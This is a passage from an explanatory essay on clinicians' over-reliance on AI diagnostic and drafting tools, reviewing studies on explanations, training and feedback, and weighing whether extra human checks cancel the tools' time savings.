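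The researchers calculated all the gains from stored scans, assuming that the radiologist corrects every error the system warns her about. They did not test radiologists, so the study shows that the system can find many doubtful outputs but not that it reduces over-reliance.

### Explanations and training

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) found that a tool's explanations did not significantly help clinicians catch its errors, although many people had hoped they would. In this randomised study, 457 US clinicians judged written cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI, and a deliberately biased model reduced it by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also showed which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced it, the fall was 9.1 points, which was not significantly better. The explanations should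 have exposed the bias, since they sometimes highlighted irrelevant parts of the image.

Later work is little more encouraging. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) gave ten Italian clinicians ten cases each and asked whether they agreed with an AI's prediction that a COVID-19 patient needed hospital or home care. Every case came with three kinds of explanation. Half the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were, but they still agreed with 86% on average. Across the 100 responses, even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones, so the over-reliance rate was at least 72%.

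In that figure, "wrong" meant only that the prediction differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions may have been debatable. The clinicians also saw the five right predictions before the five wrong ones, which may have built up their trust. Because everyone saw explanations, the study can't show whether the explanations helped or hurt. It does show that clinicians can like an explanation and still follow a lot of questionable advice. In the earlier experiment, adding written explanations to AI advice did not make participants better at correcting its errors.

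Training alone also has a weak record. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse when the model's advice contained errors. The simulated practice described earlier is more promising than a lecture because the department can measure whether people improve. One of Chow and colleagues' interviewees had found that radiologists kept reporting errors when they got regular feedback, but went back to their routine if they heard about the errors only once or twice. Penda's experience suggests that feedback can change behaviour quickly. Hospitals should reward clinicians for catching errors rather than for agreeing with the tool.

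None of these remedies has strong evidence from routine care. The benefit of restoring a lost check, though, doesn't depend on changing how a tired radiologist weighs advice. If the radiographer phones, the scan gets attention whatever the radiologist thinks of the tool.

### Do the extra checks cancel the benefit?

Hospitals buy many of these tools to save time, and one objection to more checking is that it would take that time back. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that having to click a button for every result would defeat the tool's purpose. The objection is correct for some tools. For example, doctors may take longer to edit the drafted replies than to write their own.

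More often the answer is to check selectively. Suppose a tool drafts 100 letters a day and saves three minutes on each, or 300 minutes in total. A full two-minute check of every letter would take 200 of those minutes. If doctors instead spent 30 seconds per letter checking the drugs, doses and diagnoses, and fully checked a random ten letters, checking would take about 70 minutes and leave 230 saved. They would miss some errors in the rest of the text, so the hospital should first confirm from its audits that most of the dangerous errors are in the parts they check.

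Extra checks could also teach staff to distrust a useful tool. Fang and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can waste radiologists' time and make them lose trust in the warning system. The veterinary radiologists became less willing to accept advice, whether it was good or bad. As with planted errors, a department should track under-reliance whenever it adds a safeguard, and remove the safeguard if it does more harm than good.

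The Royal College of Radiologists accepts that monitoring should not wipe out the productivity gains and recommends lighter monitoring for lower-risk tools. That is sensible as long as the hospital doesn't count as a gain any time saved by skipping necessary checks.
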